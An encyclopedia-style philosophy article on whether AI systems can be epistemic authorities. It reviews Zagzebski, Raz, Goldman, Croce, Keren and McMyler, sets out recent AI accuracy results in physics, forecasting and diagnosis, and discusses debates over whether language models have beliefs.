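# Whether AI systems can be epistemic authorities

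## Epistemic authority, and why the question arises for AI

An epistemic authority is a source that is substantially better placed than a given person to judge a given subject, and whose view gives that person a special reason to believe. Doctors are epistemic authorities for most of their patients, and teachers are for their pupils. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief, which distinguishes this kind of authority from the practical authority of a judge or police officer, which gives people reasons to act. Philosophers developed the idea for human beings. Many people now ask AI systems medical, legal and scientific questions, and philosophers have begun to consider whether these systems can be epistemic authorities too.

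A patient has felt tired and cold for months. A laboratory analyser measures a thyroid-related hormone in her blood and prints a value far above the normal range, with a flag for an underactive thyroid. Her doctor reads the printout, examines her and tells her that her thyroid is underactive. At home she types her symptoms and results into a language model, which gives the same diagnosis. She has no medical training and cannot check any of this herself. If she believes the diagnosis because the doctor told her, she believes it on the doctor's authority. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) quotes C. S. Lewis, who describes believing things on authority as believing them "because you have been told them by someone you think trustworthy". If the doctor had taught her enough endocrinology to work out the diagnosis from the hormone level, her belief would rest on the evidence instead.

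The doctor's statement is testimony. Testimony is telling others that something is so, and on most accounts it requires an intention to communicate. The analyser has no such intention. Its printout is a truth indicator, a fact that correlates reliably with the truth of a proposition, as the height of a mercury column correlates with the temperature. People also speak of the authority of instruments, theories and traditions, but Jäger suggests that the authority of persons is more fundamental because these other things are products of human inquiry. On that view, the patient's confidence in the analyser depends on trust in the people who designed and calibrated it. The language model's answer is harder to classify because it has the form of testimony, with full sentences in reply to her question, but comes from a machine.

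### Perceived, actual and recognised authority

Jäger treats authority as a five-place relation between an authority A, a believer S, a domain D, an epistemic good G and a time t. Epistemic goods include true belief, a reasonable degree of confidence, knowledge and understanding. In the simplest version, A is an epistemic authority for S if and only if S believes that A is substantially better placed than S to acquire G in D at t.

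Authority is relative to a subject, so a doctor is an authority on thyroids and perhaps not on plumbing. It can also differ between knowledge and understanding, since one person may know more facts about a subject while another understands it better. The time matters because authorities can lose their competence. If a doctor whose advice was always sound one day recommends 4,000 pills a day, her patients should stop treating her as an authority. The word "substantially" matters because a small advantage is not enough. Jäger observes that we would not normally call A an authority for S if A is right 80% of the time and S 78% of the time. How large the gap must be depends on the circumstances, including the stakes.

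The simplest version describes authority that is merely perceived. A charlatan has it over everyone he deceives, and two people can have it over each other if each thinks the other is better placed. Actual authority, which Jäger calls *de facto*, doesn't depend on what S believes and requires only that A be substantially better placed than S. Two people therefore can't be *de facto* authorities for each other. The relation is also transitive, so if a professor of endocrinology is substantially better placed than the doctor, and the doctor than the patient, the professor is a *de facto* authority for the patient.

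Jäger prefers a combination of the two. A is a recognised authority for S when S correctly believes that A is substantially better placed. Recognised authority still runs one way, but it does not always carry over from one person to the next, since the patient may never have heard of the professor. Jäger also describes a functional version, in which S must correctly believe that A is able and willing to help S reach S's epistemic goals, and A's ability to help must come from A's better position. A brilliant endocrinologist who cannot or will not explain anything to a layperson does not meet this standard.

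The distinction between perceived and actual authority matters in practice for language models. Fluent answers can lead users to see a system as an authority in a domain where it is unreliable, and a user who distrusts all machines will not recognise the authority of a system that really is better placed than they are to answer a question.

### Expertise and trust

An expert is someone whose knowledge or skill in a field passes a threshold that the community sets. On Alvin Goldman's influential account, which Jäger discusses, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and a very substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. Expertise in this sense doesn't depend on who is asking, but an authority is always an authority for somebody. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish.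 A friend who telephones from another continent is an authority on whether the sun is shining there because she can look out of the window. An endocrinologist who will not talk to laypeople is an expert but not an authority for them in the functional sense. A language model could therefore be an authority for one user and not for another, and falling short of the best specialists would not by itself rule it out.

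Trust is more than reliance. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will work. The patient relies on the analyser when she takes its reading as correct. If the machine is faulty, she will be disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by it. A doctor who lied to her, or who never looked at the results, would have betrayed her. Jäger cites the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trust involves accepted vulnerability, and Jon Elster's idea that it means lowering one's guard. Jäger adds that trust comes in degrees, so a person can lower her guard only partly. When people say they trust a chatbot, they may mean only that they rely on it.

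### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine what it computes. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After many such adjustments, the parameters store a vast amount of information about the world, which *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls parametric knowledge.

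Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's outputs and a training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Unlike pretraining, which favours whatever matches the text, true or false, fine-tuning can favour correct answers, at least on questions where people or programs can check them.

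When the patient submits her question, the finished model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Many current systems generate a long stretch of working before the answer. Developers also connect models to tools such as web search and code execution, and researchers call the combination an agent.

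### How accurate current systems are

In some domains, AI systems are now better placed to answer questions correctly than most or all of the people who use them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics with no published answers. Most extended a known technique to a new case, such as adapting a gravitational calculation from five spacetime dimensions to four. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and tools for running code, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web search it solved 46. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts who had supplied the problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected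 ones.

Chandra and colleagues believe that no single physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the collection. They ran each system only once, so differences of a few problems may be chance. A more important limit is that every problem was a well-posed calculation with a checkable answer. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are not good at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, or at judging which problems are interesting. In Jäger's terms, the domain D in which Astra is better placed than nearly everyone is calculation from a clearly stated problem, which is much narrower than theoretical physics.

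AI systems and human experts are more evenly matched in forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. As in Jäger's example of the 80% and the 78%, the gap is too small for either team to be an authority for the other. However, most people who want a forecast are not professionals, and language models were already forecasting better than the median member of the public by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*.

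In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of clinicians. It chooses what to ask about the patient's history, decides which tests to order and revises its hypotheses as results come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians without reference materials correctly diagnosed 22%, and physicians with textbooks and internet search 36% (Park, *"Better than a doctor"*, Korean news report, 2026).

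Those figures overstate the advantage over the care patients would actually get, because hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or a team, and the comparison included neither. The evaluation was also a simulation and did not establish how patients would fare, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. An earlier study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), compared a language model with board-certified physicians on real, randomly selected emergency-room cases in Boston. The comparison covered triage, the first evaluation by a doctor and admission, and the model did better. It worked from text alone, though, while a clinician at the bedside also has images, sounds and nonverbal cues, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*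 (2026) notes.

The advantage does not appear everywhere in medicine either. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in rheumatology in which a language model cleared by European regulators for diagnosis reduced the time per case but did not improve accuracy. The choice of system matters as much as the field. Given the same physics problems and web access as Astra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27. In the forecasting comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A user therefore cannot assume that whichever AI system she consults is better placed than she is.

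### What else authority might require

AI systems often do have superior accuracy, but some philosophers who accept this still don't consider them authorities. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) acknowledge the impressive results reported for medical AI but conclude that it is a tool for doctors, because medicine looks for causes while medical AI offers statistically accurate correlations. The dispute is over what an authority needs besides a good record, and four proposed requirements recur.

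One possible requirement for epistemic authority is belief. A patient who defers to her doctor adopts the doctor's view of her thyroid, and a view seems to need someone who holds it. Beliefs have intentionality, which means they are about something, as the doctor's belief is about this patient's thyroid. If an authority must have beliefs, an AI system qualifies only if some state of it is about the world in this way. On some accounts, an authority must also have understanding, a grasp of how the facts in a domain are related.

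Another candidate is communicative intention. The doctor intends to inform the patient, and intends her to recognise that intention. If authority works through testimony, and testimony requires such an intention, then a language model can be an authority only if its output expresses one. Marchal and colleagues note that scholars still dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions as humans do.

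Some accounts focus on how the authority arrives at its view, and require an agent who reasons. They centre on reason-responsiveness, which means forming and revising views in response to relevant reasons and not to irrelevant influences. A reason-responsive doctor changes her diagnosis when a repeat blood test comes back normal, but keeps it when the patient merely looks unhappy with it. Linda Zagzebski, whose theory has shaped much of the current debate, describes an authority as someone who does what the believer would do if the believer were more conscientious or better at getting the truth.

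The remaining candidate is answerability, which means being properly open to demands to justify what one has said, and to criticism if one cannot. The patient may ask the doctor why she ruled out anaemia, and may hold it against the doctor if she has no answer. The patient can also ask the language model and get a reply, but it is a further question whether the system is then answering for its diagnosis or only producing more text about it. That question is separate from whether the diagnosis is correct and from how far the patient should defer to it.

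## What the classical accounts require of an authority

The most influential account of epistemic authority is Linda Zagzebski's, which she adapted from the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of legal and political authority. Other philosophers have since revised or rejected parts of her account, and their theories differ widely in what they require of the authority itself. In Zagzebski's theory, the most prominent requirement is conscientiousness, which applies mainly to the person who believes the authority.

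### Raz on practical authority

Raz's central question in *The Problem of Authority* is what could justify one person in subjecting her will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities are legitimate when they help people do what those people already have reason to do. Suppose a city's water board finds bacteria in the supply and orders residents to boil their tap water. The residents already had reason to avoid the bacteria but couldn't see them. By following the order, they act on that reason.

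Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A water board that orders residents to boil their tap water should do so because the water is unsafe, not because a councillor sells bottled water. Under the preemption thesis, a directive is a reason that replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. A resident who treats the order as authoritative doesn't weigh it against her impression that the water looks clear. Under the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that A has legitimate authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

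McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, explains the exclusion by distinguishing first-order from second-order reasons. A first-order reason counts for or against doing something. For example, the fact that the water looks clear counts against boiling it. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on some first-order reason. The board's order is both a first-order reason to boil the water and a second-order reason not to act on certain reasons against boiling it. The resident may still think about how clear the water looks, but she should not act on it.

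For Raz, authority is a normative power, an ability to change what people have reason to do by performing an act. The act, such as giving an order or signing a contract, must be of a kind that people generally perform only when they want to bring about such a change. The person need not have that aim every time, since someone can sign a binding contract without realising it.

Raz also holds that people are justified in following an authority's directives only if they can form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. Placani calls this the knowability condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Even a competent water board would fail this condition if the residents could not find out that it was competent.

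Raz thought that expert advice works in a similar way. In a passage that McMyler quotes, he writes that "the point of theoretical authority is to enable me to conform to reason", meaning reasons for belief. He also writes that people benefit from the advice only if they let it replace their own assessment of the evidence. Raz discussed this only in passing, and Zagzebski developed it into a full theory.

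### Zagzebski's account of authority over belief

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski argues that people who value governing themselves should still accept some beliefs on authority. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she describes her preemption thesis as being about what it means to take someone as an authority. It holds that if A is an authority for me, then the fact that A believes a proposition p is a reason for me to believe p that "replaces my other reasons ...".

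Suppose the patient with the thyroid problem had suspected anaemia because she was pale. If she takes her doctor as an authority, the doctor's belief replaces her pallor as her reason for believing one diagnosis or the other. Zagzebski (2017) explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that the replaced reasons still support beliefs outside the authority's scope. For example, the patient's pallor may still be her reason for thinking that her friends will ask whether she is ill. Critics dispute whether anyone should preempt in this way, and so how much weight an authority's view deserves.

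A related condition is content-independence, which Anne Baril sets out in her review of the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. A person's reason for adopting an authority's belief doesn't depend on what the belief is. If the doctor had believed that the thyroid was normal, the patient would have had reason to believe that instead.

Zagzebski offers two counterparts to Raz's normal justification thesis. In the first, A's authority for me is justified by my conscientious judgment that I am more likely to reach a true belief and avoid a false one if I believe what A believes than if I work the question out myself. In the second, I must conscientiously judge that believing what A believes is more likely than working the question out myself to give me a belief that will survive my conscientious self-reflection.

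Both versions require the believer to make the judgment, and to make it conscientiously. A patient must consider carefully whether she would do better by believing her doctor. The doctor only has to be the better means of reaching the goal. Neither version sets conditions on the doctor's motives, way of reasoning or willingness to explain herself. Baril adds that when an authority tells the believer something, the ultimate justification is the fact that the believer does better by accepting it, not just her judgment that she will.

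### Conscientiousness and self-reflection

Conscientiousness, in Zagzebski's sense, is using one's faculties as well as one can to reach the truth. It comes in degrees. Anderson (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Conscientious Belief*, notes that it requires self-awareness and self-monitoring as well as care.

The notion rests on the idea that people can compare their beliefs with the world only through other perceptions, memories and beliefs, which might also be mistaken. If the patient doubts her memory of a test result, she can look at the printout, but then she relies on her eyes. Philosophers call this problem epistemic circularity. Zagzebski concludes that everyone has to begin by trusting their own faculties, because every attempt to test them already uses them.

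People can still notice that something has gone wrong when their mental states conflict. Zagzebski calls the experience of this conflict dissonance. Someone who seems to remember turning off the lawn sprinklers, and then hears them come on, drops the apparent memory without thinking. Other conflicts take reflection. If a doctor and a nurse tell a patient different things, she has to ask herself which one she trusts more on this question, and why.

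On Zagzebski's view, being rational means doing better what people already do naturally, which includes resolving dissonance. Conscientious self-reflection means resolving dissonance carefully, with the aim of truth, and taking into account everything in one's mind, including emotions and what other people have said. She holds that the only test a person has for a belief is whether it survives this kind of reflection, now and in the future. For her, a reason for a belief is whatever a conscientiously self-reflective person would take to indicate that the belief is true.

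The reviewers Alex, Joly Chock, Mallard and Matheson objected that people can restore harmony in the wrong way. A father who cannot bear to believe that his son has died in a war might give up every belief that conflicts with his son being alive. Zagzebski replied that the father would have to keep inventing reasons to distrust sources he had always trusted. He would not be conscientious, because he would be trying to preserve the belief rather than find out whether it was true. This is a good answer, but it means that harmony matters only as a sign of truth.

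Anderson raises the more practical difficulty that people often can't tell whether they are being conscientious. A hard-working student may not know until the results arrive whether he did his best in an exam, and people who fail like to believe they did their best. A patient could therefore judge a source carelessly while sincerely believing she had been careful. Zagzebski accepts that prejudiced people often fail to notice their prejudices even when they reflect as carefully as they can. She takes this as a further reason to trust others, whose different experience can expose the mistake.

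### Whether self-reflection makes a belief rational

Orozco and King (2014), in *Conscientious Self-Reflection to the Rescue?*, argue that conscientious self-reflection is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational belief. They take Zagzebski to require that a believer conscientiously judge now that her belief will survive her later reflection. They then describe a physicist who carefully designs her experiments, repeats them many times, carefully assesses the data and comes to believe that the Higgs boson exists. She never asks what her future self will think, yet her belief still seems perfectly rational, so the judgment about the future is not necessary. Most people rarely or never make such judgments, so if rationality required them, very few beliefs would be rational.

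Orozco and King change the story to show that the judgment is not sufficient. The physicist now conscientiously predicts that her future self will believe in the particle, and she adopts the belief for that reason alone. But a cognitive malfunction has made her badly misjudge the evidence for her prediction, so both the prediction and the belief based on it are irrational.

Zagzebski replies that they have misunderstood the norm. It requires people to form their beliefs in a way that will survive reflection, but they don't need to ask themselves whether a belief will survive it. On this reading, the physicist is rational. If the physicist has reason to expect different data in future, she should hold her belief provisionally. Otherwise her belief includes a bet that later evidence will not overturn it, and Zagzebski thinks people make such bets all the time.

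This answers the objection that the physicist never thinks about her future self, but it leaves a problem that Orozco and King had already raised for this reading of the theory. A belief can be rational on Monday's evidence even if new evidence refutes it on Friday. A belief that someone holds for a bad reason on Monday can also survive because she has found a good reason by Friday. Zagzebski could say that a bet can be sensible even if it loses, but then the belief is rational because of the quality of the evidence when the person formed it, and survival is only a sign of that quality. Her reply also does not address the physicist's malfunction.

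If the objection succeeds, it counts against Zagzebski's standard for the believer. A defender could instead require only that the patient have good evidence that her doctor is more likely to be right than she is. The requirements for the doctor would stay the same.

### Thermometers and GPS devices

Zagzebski explicitly extends her account to machines, writing in a passage from the book that McMyler quotes that it "applies to inanimate objects like GPS systems, thermometers, and other instruments". Baril reads the passage the same way and reports that even a strategy can be an authority in this sense. Zagzebski later explained that if someone knows better than I do what my reasons support, she knew it before she told me anything, so her belief can guide me even if she never speaks to me. In one of Zagzebski's examples, I am unsure where a lecture is and follow people I know are going to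 it. A GPS device can be authoritative for me on the same grounds.

The classical accounts therefore do not exclude machines altogether. On the most influential of them, the laboratory analyser is an authority for the patient about her hormone level if she conscientiously judges that she will do better by believing its reading. A language model would be an authority for her on any subject where she could judge the same of its answers. The machine need not be conscientious, intend anything or be accountable for anything. It need not have beliefs either, although Zagzebski words the preemption thesis in terms of what the authority believes, so the thesis can apply to a thermometer only if a reading may take the place of a belief.

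Zagzebski regards this as a thin kind of authority and is more interested in authority between persons. There, the source must have qualities that I trust in myself, because finding them in her is my reason for trusting her. Zagzebski's argument starts from the trust I must have in my own faculties. When I look carefully at other people, I find that they share my natural desire for truth and my general powers. I ought to treat like cases alike, so I ought to trust them too. Another person's belief therefore always gives me some reason to share it, though often a weak one, and the reason is stronger if she formed the belief conscientiously. If she has "more of the qualities I trust in myself", she can be an authority for me.

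This argument supports giving another person some trust from the start, but it doesn't support trusting a thermometer, which has no desire for truth. An instrument deserves trust only once there is evidence that it is accurate.

Baril doubts that Zagzebski's argument works even for people. On her reading, Zagzebski's ground for trusting myself is that distrust would leave my mind in conflict. Baril imagines someone who trusts herself because she will get a cupcake for doing so. The cupcake gives her no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties are to hers, unless she will also get one for trusting him. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zagzebski also thinks that nothing would count as a reason without self-trust. Still, my having to rely on my own faculties does not obviously give me a reason to rely on someone else's.

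Anderson asks whether an authority must be more conscientious than I am or could simply have more evidence. Zagzebski's definition allows either, since it covers someone who is more conscientious than I am *or* better at getting the truth. An instrument could meet only the second condition.

Zagzebski also distinguishes the authority of someone's belief from the authority of her testimony. When the doctor tells the patient the diagnosis, the patient has to trust the doctor's sincerity as well as her accuracy. On Zagzebski's view, a person who tells someone something asks for trust and accepts the burden of believing conscientiously for the hearer as well as for herself. The authority of testimony requires the speaker to intend to communicate and to accept responsibility, neither of which a thermometer can do.

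### Goldman and Croce on experts and novices

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) requires an expert to have a large stock of true beliefs and to be able to use them to answer new questions correctly. Someone who had memorised an endocrinology textbook but could not use it to interpret an unfamiliar set of symptoms would not be an expert.

Goldman requires the believer to have evidence about the source. If a stranger in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition, whether a passer-by should believe it depends partly on whether she recognises him as a mathematics professor or sees that he is nine years old. In another example, a driver resting in a parked car with her eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic. She may well have reason to believe him, but not after she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. Such evidence concerns the source's sincerity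 as well as the source's ability and opportunity to know the truth. It has much the same role for Goldman as the conscientious judgment has for Zagzebski.

Goldman defines expertise in terms of beliefs, so a system without beliefs cannot be an expert in his sense, however well it answers new questions. He later proposed defining experts by their ability to help laypeople, which a machine might have without beliefs. Grundmann rejects that definition in *Experts*, arguing that experts may be very bad at teaching.

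Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, uses the same point to separate experts from authorities. Experts need virtues such as curiosity, creativity and intellectual courage, which help them find and solve new problems. Authorities need virtues directed at the novice, such as generosity and a sense of what the novice needs and can follow. For A to be what Croce calls an authority of belief for S, A must be more conscientious than S in the domain, S must consider A an authority, and A must be sensitive to S's needs and act on that sensitivity. An authority of understanding also makes extensive use of the other novice-directed virtues.

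An authority of understanding does not have to state the answer. In one of Croce's examples, a child believes that boats float because fish hold them up. His grandmother asks him how many fish are under a large yacht, why no fishermen are trying to catch them, and whether fish hold him up when he lies in the water. He works out for himself that he was wrong.

Croce thus requires every authority to be conscientious, which rules out thermometers. He also thinks that an authority needs a relationship with the believer, because without one the authority cannot notice what the believer needs. This goes further than Zagzebski's account. She calls an expert an authority only in a weak sense, since the expert and the layperson may have no relationship, but Anderson points out that on her account an authority need not even know that the believer exists. Croce's argument for the relationship is not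 decisive, since the writer of a good textbook can foresee the needs of readers she will never meet.

### Keren and McMyler on believing a person

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, distinguishes trusting a person from using what she provides as evidence. Suppose Trevor makes a claim and says "Trust me". If I believe him without considering my other evidence, he cannot criticise me for not considering it, because he would be taking back his invitation to trust him. Suppose instead that Esther deliberately gives me very good evidence for the same claim. If I believe it without looking at anything else, she can say that I was right but should have considered all the evidence first. For Keren, trusting someone means giving up certain precautions, so parents who install cameras throughout the house do not trust the babysitter.

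People can trust someone who is not an authority for them, as when a doctor trusts a patient's report that she has felt cold for months. In Keren's view, an authority differs from a trustworthy layperson because she can give others a duty to let her view replace their own weighing of the evidence. It would be irresponsible for the patient to work out her own diagnosis instead of accepting the doctor's, but the doctor does nothing wrong by checking the patient's report. Zagzebski prefers not to speak of duties, but she sees no serious disagreement with Keren on this point.

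Keren disagrees with Zagzebski about what an authority must have. A government can create a reason where there was none, for example by ordering everyone to drive on the left. An expert cannot create reasons for belief in this way. If she has no good reason for what she believes, her word gives others only a misleading reason to believe it. Keren concludes that epistemic authority is a power to pass on good reasons that the authority already has. Zagzebski finds the contrast interesting, but takes it to concern how to exercise authority responsibly, not the position of the person who defers.

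Keren's case of Al and Sue is meant to show that a person can be more reliable than you are and still not reliable enough to believe. Al is ignorant about a subject. Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to be wrong about it than he is, but still very likely to be wrong. By the truth-based justification thesis, Al should believe Sue. Yet if someone asks him how he knows, he can't reply that his own guess would have been worse. Zagzebski acknowledges in her book that the thesis is not sufficient in a case like this. Keren's remedy is to require that Al be justified in thinking that Sue has good reasons for her belief.

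That remedy is stronger than Sue's case requires. A rule that an authority must be reliable, not just less unreliable than the believer, would also disqualify Sue, but a good thermometer would satisfy it. On Keren's account the thermometer would fail because it has no reasons for its reading. It would be more like the evidence Esther supplies than like Esther herself. To exclude machines, Keren therefore needs his argument about passing on reasons, not just the example of Sue.

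McMyler excludes them for a different reason. If authority is a normative power in Raz's sense, then exercising it requires the kind of act people perform to change what others have reason to do. Holding a belief is not such an act. A gardener may copy her neighbour's methods and trust the neighbour's beliefs completely, but the neighbour has not told her to do or believe anything. McMyler concludes that on Raz's conception there is no authority of belief, only authority of testimony. Thermometers and the people walking to the lecture are therefore not authorities on this conception.

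McMyler also argues that preemption cannot be what makes authority distinctive, because instruments can provide preemptive reasons too. A driver may let a GPS device's directions replace her own sense of the way without obeying the device or submitting to its will. He admits that this contrast is less clear for belief, since believing a climate scientist may involve no more submission than believing a thermometer. He suggests that the difference lies in responsibility. When I believe what someone tells me, I hand her part of the responsibility for my belief, and she accepts it. I cannot do this with an instrument, because only agents can bear responsibility. McMyler mentions that instruments might derive authority from their designers, but thinks this would require distinguishing original from derived authority.

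According to Jäger, on accounts that treat telling as an offer of assurance, a hearer who is challenged to justify her belief may refer the challenge to the speaker. The patient can tell a sceptical relative to ask her doctor. If she had relied only on the analyser, she would have to defend that reliance herself or find a person who could vouch for the machine.

Zagzebski accepts much of McMyler's argument, agreeing that the power to give preemptive reasons is not enough for "authority in its most interesting sense" and that the relationship between persons makes their authority stronger than a navigation system's. She still counts the weaker kind as authority because people can have good reason to let someone's belief or an instrument's reading settle a question when nobody has told them anything. Whether to call this authority is partly a question about words, but there is also a substantive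 question about whether someone else shares responsibility for the result.

### The requirements compared

The table covers only what each account requires of the source, so it leaves out the conscientious judgment that Zagzebski requires of the believer. "Reasoning" includes conscientiousness and having good reasons for one's view.

| Account | Belief | Intention to communicate | Reasoning | Answerability |
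|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raz: practical authority | No | Yes, in issuing directives | Directives should rest on reasons that apply to the subject | Not a stated condition |
| Zagzebski: thin authority, including instruments | No, if a reading can replace a belief | No | No | No |
| Zagzebski: a person with the qualities I trust in myself | Yes | No | Yes, conscientiousness | No |
| Zagzebski: authority of testimony | Yes | Yes | Yes, conscientiousness | Yes, as responsibility for the hearer's belief |
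| Goldman: expertise (2001 definition) | Yes | No | Partly, as the ability to answer new questions | No |
| Croce: authority of belief or understanding | Implied by conscientiousness | Not a separate condition | Yes, conscientiousness | No |
| Keren: power to pass on good reasons | Yes | Not always, since a known belief can be enough | Yes, good reasons for the belief | Not a stated condition |
| McMyler: authority of testimony | Not a separate condition | Yes, an act of telling | Implied, since only agents can bear responsibility | Yes, as responsibility for the hearer's belief |

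## Whether an authority must have beliefs and understanding

On Goldman's and Keren's accounts, only something with beliefs can be an expert or an authority. Many philosophers hold that AI systems have no beliefs. Together, these views give a short argument against AI authority:

1. An epistemic authority on a subject knows or understands more about it than the person for whom it is an authority.
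2. Anything that knows or understands a subject has beliefs about it, or states very like beliefs.
3. AI systems have no beliefs and no states very like them.
4. Therefore, AI systems are not epistemic authorities.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Much of the dispute is about whether AI systems have beliefs, but the assumption that an authority must itself know more than the novice is at least as open to doubt.

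### How knowledge and understanding involve belief

Most epistemologists think that knowing something involves believing it. A doctor who has formed no view about a patient's thyroid doesn't know that it is underactive, even if the test results are on her desk. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a possible exception, a man who insists he never learned any English history but answers many questions about it correctly while thinking he is guessing. Radford thought the man knew the answers without believing them. Even so, the man has stored the dates and draws on them when he answers, which is very like believing them.

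*The social fabric of understanding* (Jäger and Malfatti, 2020) is about understanding a whole subject, such as climate change. It starts from Catherine Elgin's view that people gain this understanding by adjusting their beliefs, methods, standards and goals until each supports the others. Elgin also includes acceptances, which are claims that someone is willing to reason from without necessarily believing them. For example, a physicist can reason from the ideal gas law while knowing that no real gas is ideal.

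If acceptance is enough for understanding, a machine might understand a subject without believing anything, because it could reliably draw inferences from stored claims. In *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, Baggio asks whether AI systems can give people knowledge and understanding that the systems lack. Baggio thinks that someone who understands a phenomenon must not only draw the right inferences but also be able to reflect on the content and endorse it from a first-person perspective. On this stricter view, a system could pass every test of inference and still not understand, because it lacks that perspective.

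### The case against AI belief

Pretraining adjusts a language model to predict text, so critics describe the result as autocomplete on a huge scale and conclude that it believes nothing. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "Just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is just linen and cotton, with no value. Similarly, a system that predicts text might also have beliefs.

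A better version of the argument is that a model's fluent sentences are weaker evidence of belief than a person's are. When a person says that Paris is the capital of France, the best explanation is usually that she believes it. A model trained to continue human text would produce the same sentence whether or not it had beliefs, because people who had beliefs wrote the text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments of this kind, along with arguments that the apparently human abilities of language models break down in unfamiliar conditions. It concludes that both weaken the case for AI minds but that neither is decisive.

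Another argument is that nothing in a machine has meaning of its own. In *¿Es la inteligencia artificial doxástica un igual epistémico?*, Murcia Carbonell (2024) agrees with John Searle that computers manipulate symbols according to their form, without understanding what they mean. A system can find a cancer in a scan as accurately as an experienced oncologist without knowing what "cancer" means. Murcia Carbonell therefore concludes that these systems reproduce attitudes like belief but don't have them.

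Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality from derived intentionality. A thirsty person's desire has intrinsic intentionality because it is about water in its own right. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" has derived intentionality because it is about thirst only through French speakers' use of it. On a common view, a language model's output also has derived intentionality. "Your thyroid is underactive" means what it does because of how English speakers use the words, just as it would in a printed encyclopaedia. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who accepts that the outputs are meaningful but thinks that this may not be enough for understanding or thought.

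Words keep their ordinary meaning even when the speaker doesn't mean them, as in the example of a doctor in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). A patient can therefore read a model's answer as a claim about her thyroid even if the model means nothing by it. Whether the model has a belief about her thyroid is harder to settle, because a belief also requires some state of the model to be about her thyroid.

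Cappelen and Dever reply that human beliefs also get much of their content from outside. Alex, for example, believes that quarks come in three colours. She could not have had this thought before she learned the words, which already had their meaning. Even her perceptual beliefs owe their content partly to evolution, which shaped her senses to represent some things and not others. If this makes content derived, then derived content is compatible with belief. The reply convincingly answers the objection that a model's content comes from other people's language, but it doesn't establish that a model has any state that works as Alex's beliefs do.

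In *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, Sambrotta (2023) takes a different view of content. Following Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, he holds that a claim has content because of its place in a network of inferences. Someone who understands "the ball is red all over" knows it implies that the ball is coloured and rules out that it is green. Computers make such inferences too, but Sambrotta thinks they merely have a tendency to make them. To follow a rule of inference, a speaker must be responsible for getting it right, and he thinks today's systems cannot be. His argument depends on whether AI systems can be responsible in this way, and no discovery about what happens inside them would refute it.

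Murcia Carbonell also argues that a language model replies with whatever opinion is statistically most accepted. If that were true, its answers would express no view of its own, and it could never correct the majority. But this no longer describes the best systems well. GPT-6 Astra solved physics problems that had no published answers, so it was not repeating popular opinion, though this doesn't prove that it believed its answers.

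### Ferrario, Facchini and Termine on understanding

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that predictive accuracy is not enough for expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise through the abilities and intellectual character of the person who has them. On this view, an expert must have the right relation to understanding and show certain intellectual abilities. They argue that AI systems do neither, so people have no general obligation to rely on a system just because its predictions are very accurate. *New Publication*, a summary by the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics, reports that they also apply this conclusion to language models, but allow that AI can have a weak kind of authority in some contexts. They think a person and an AI system working together can be a full expert.

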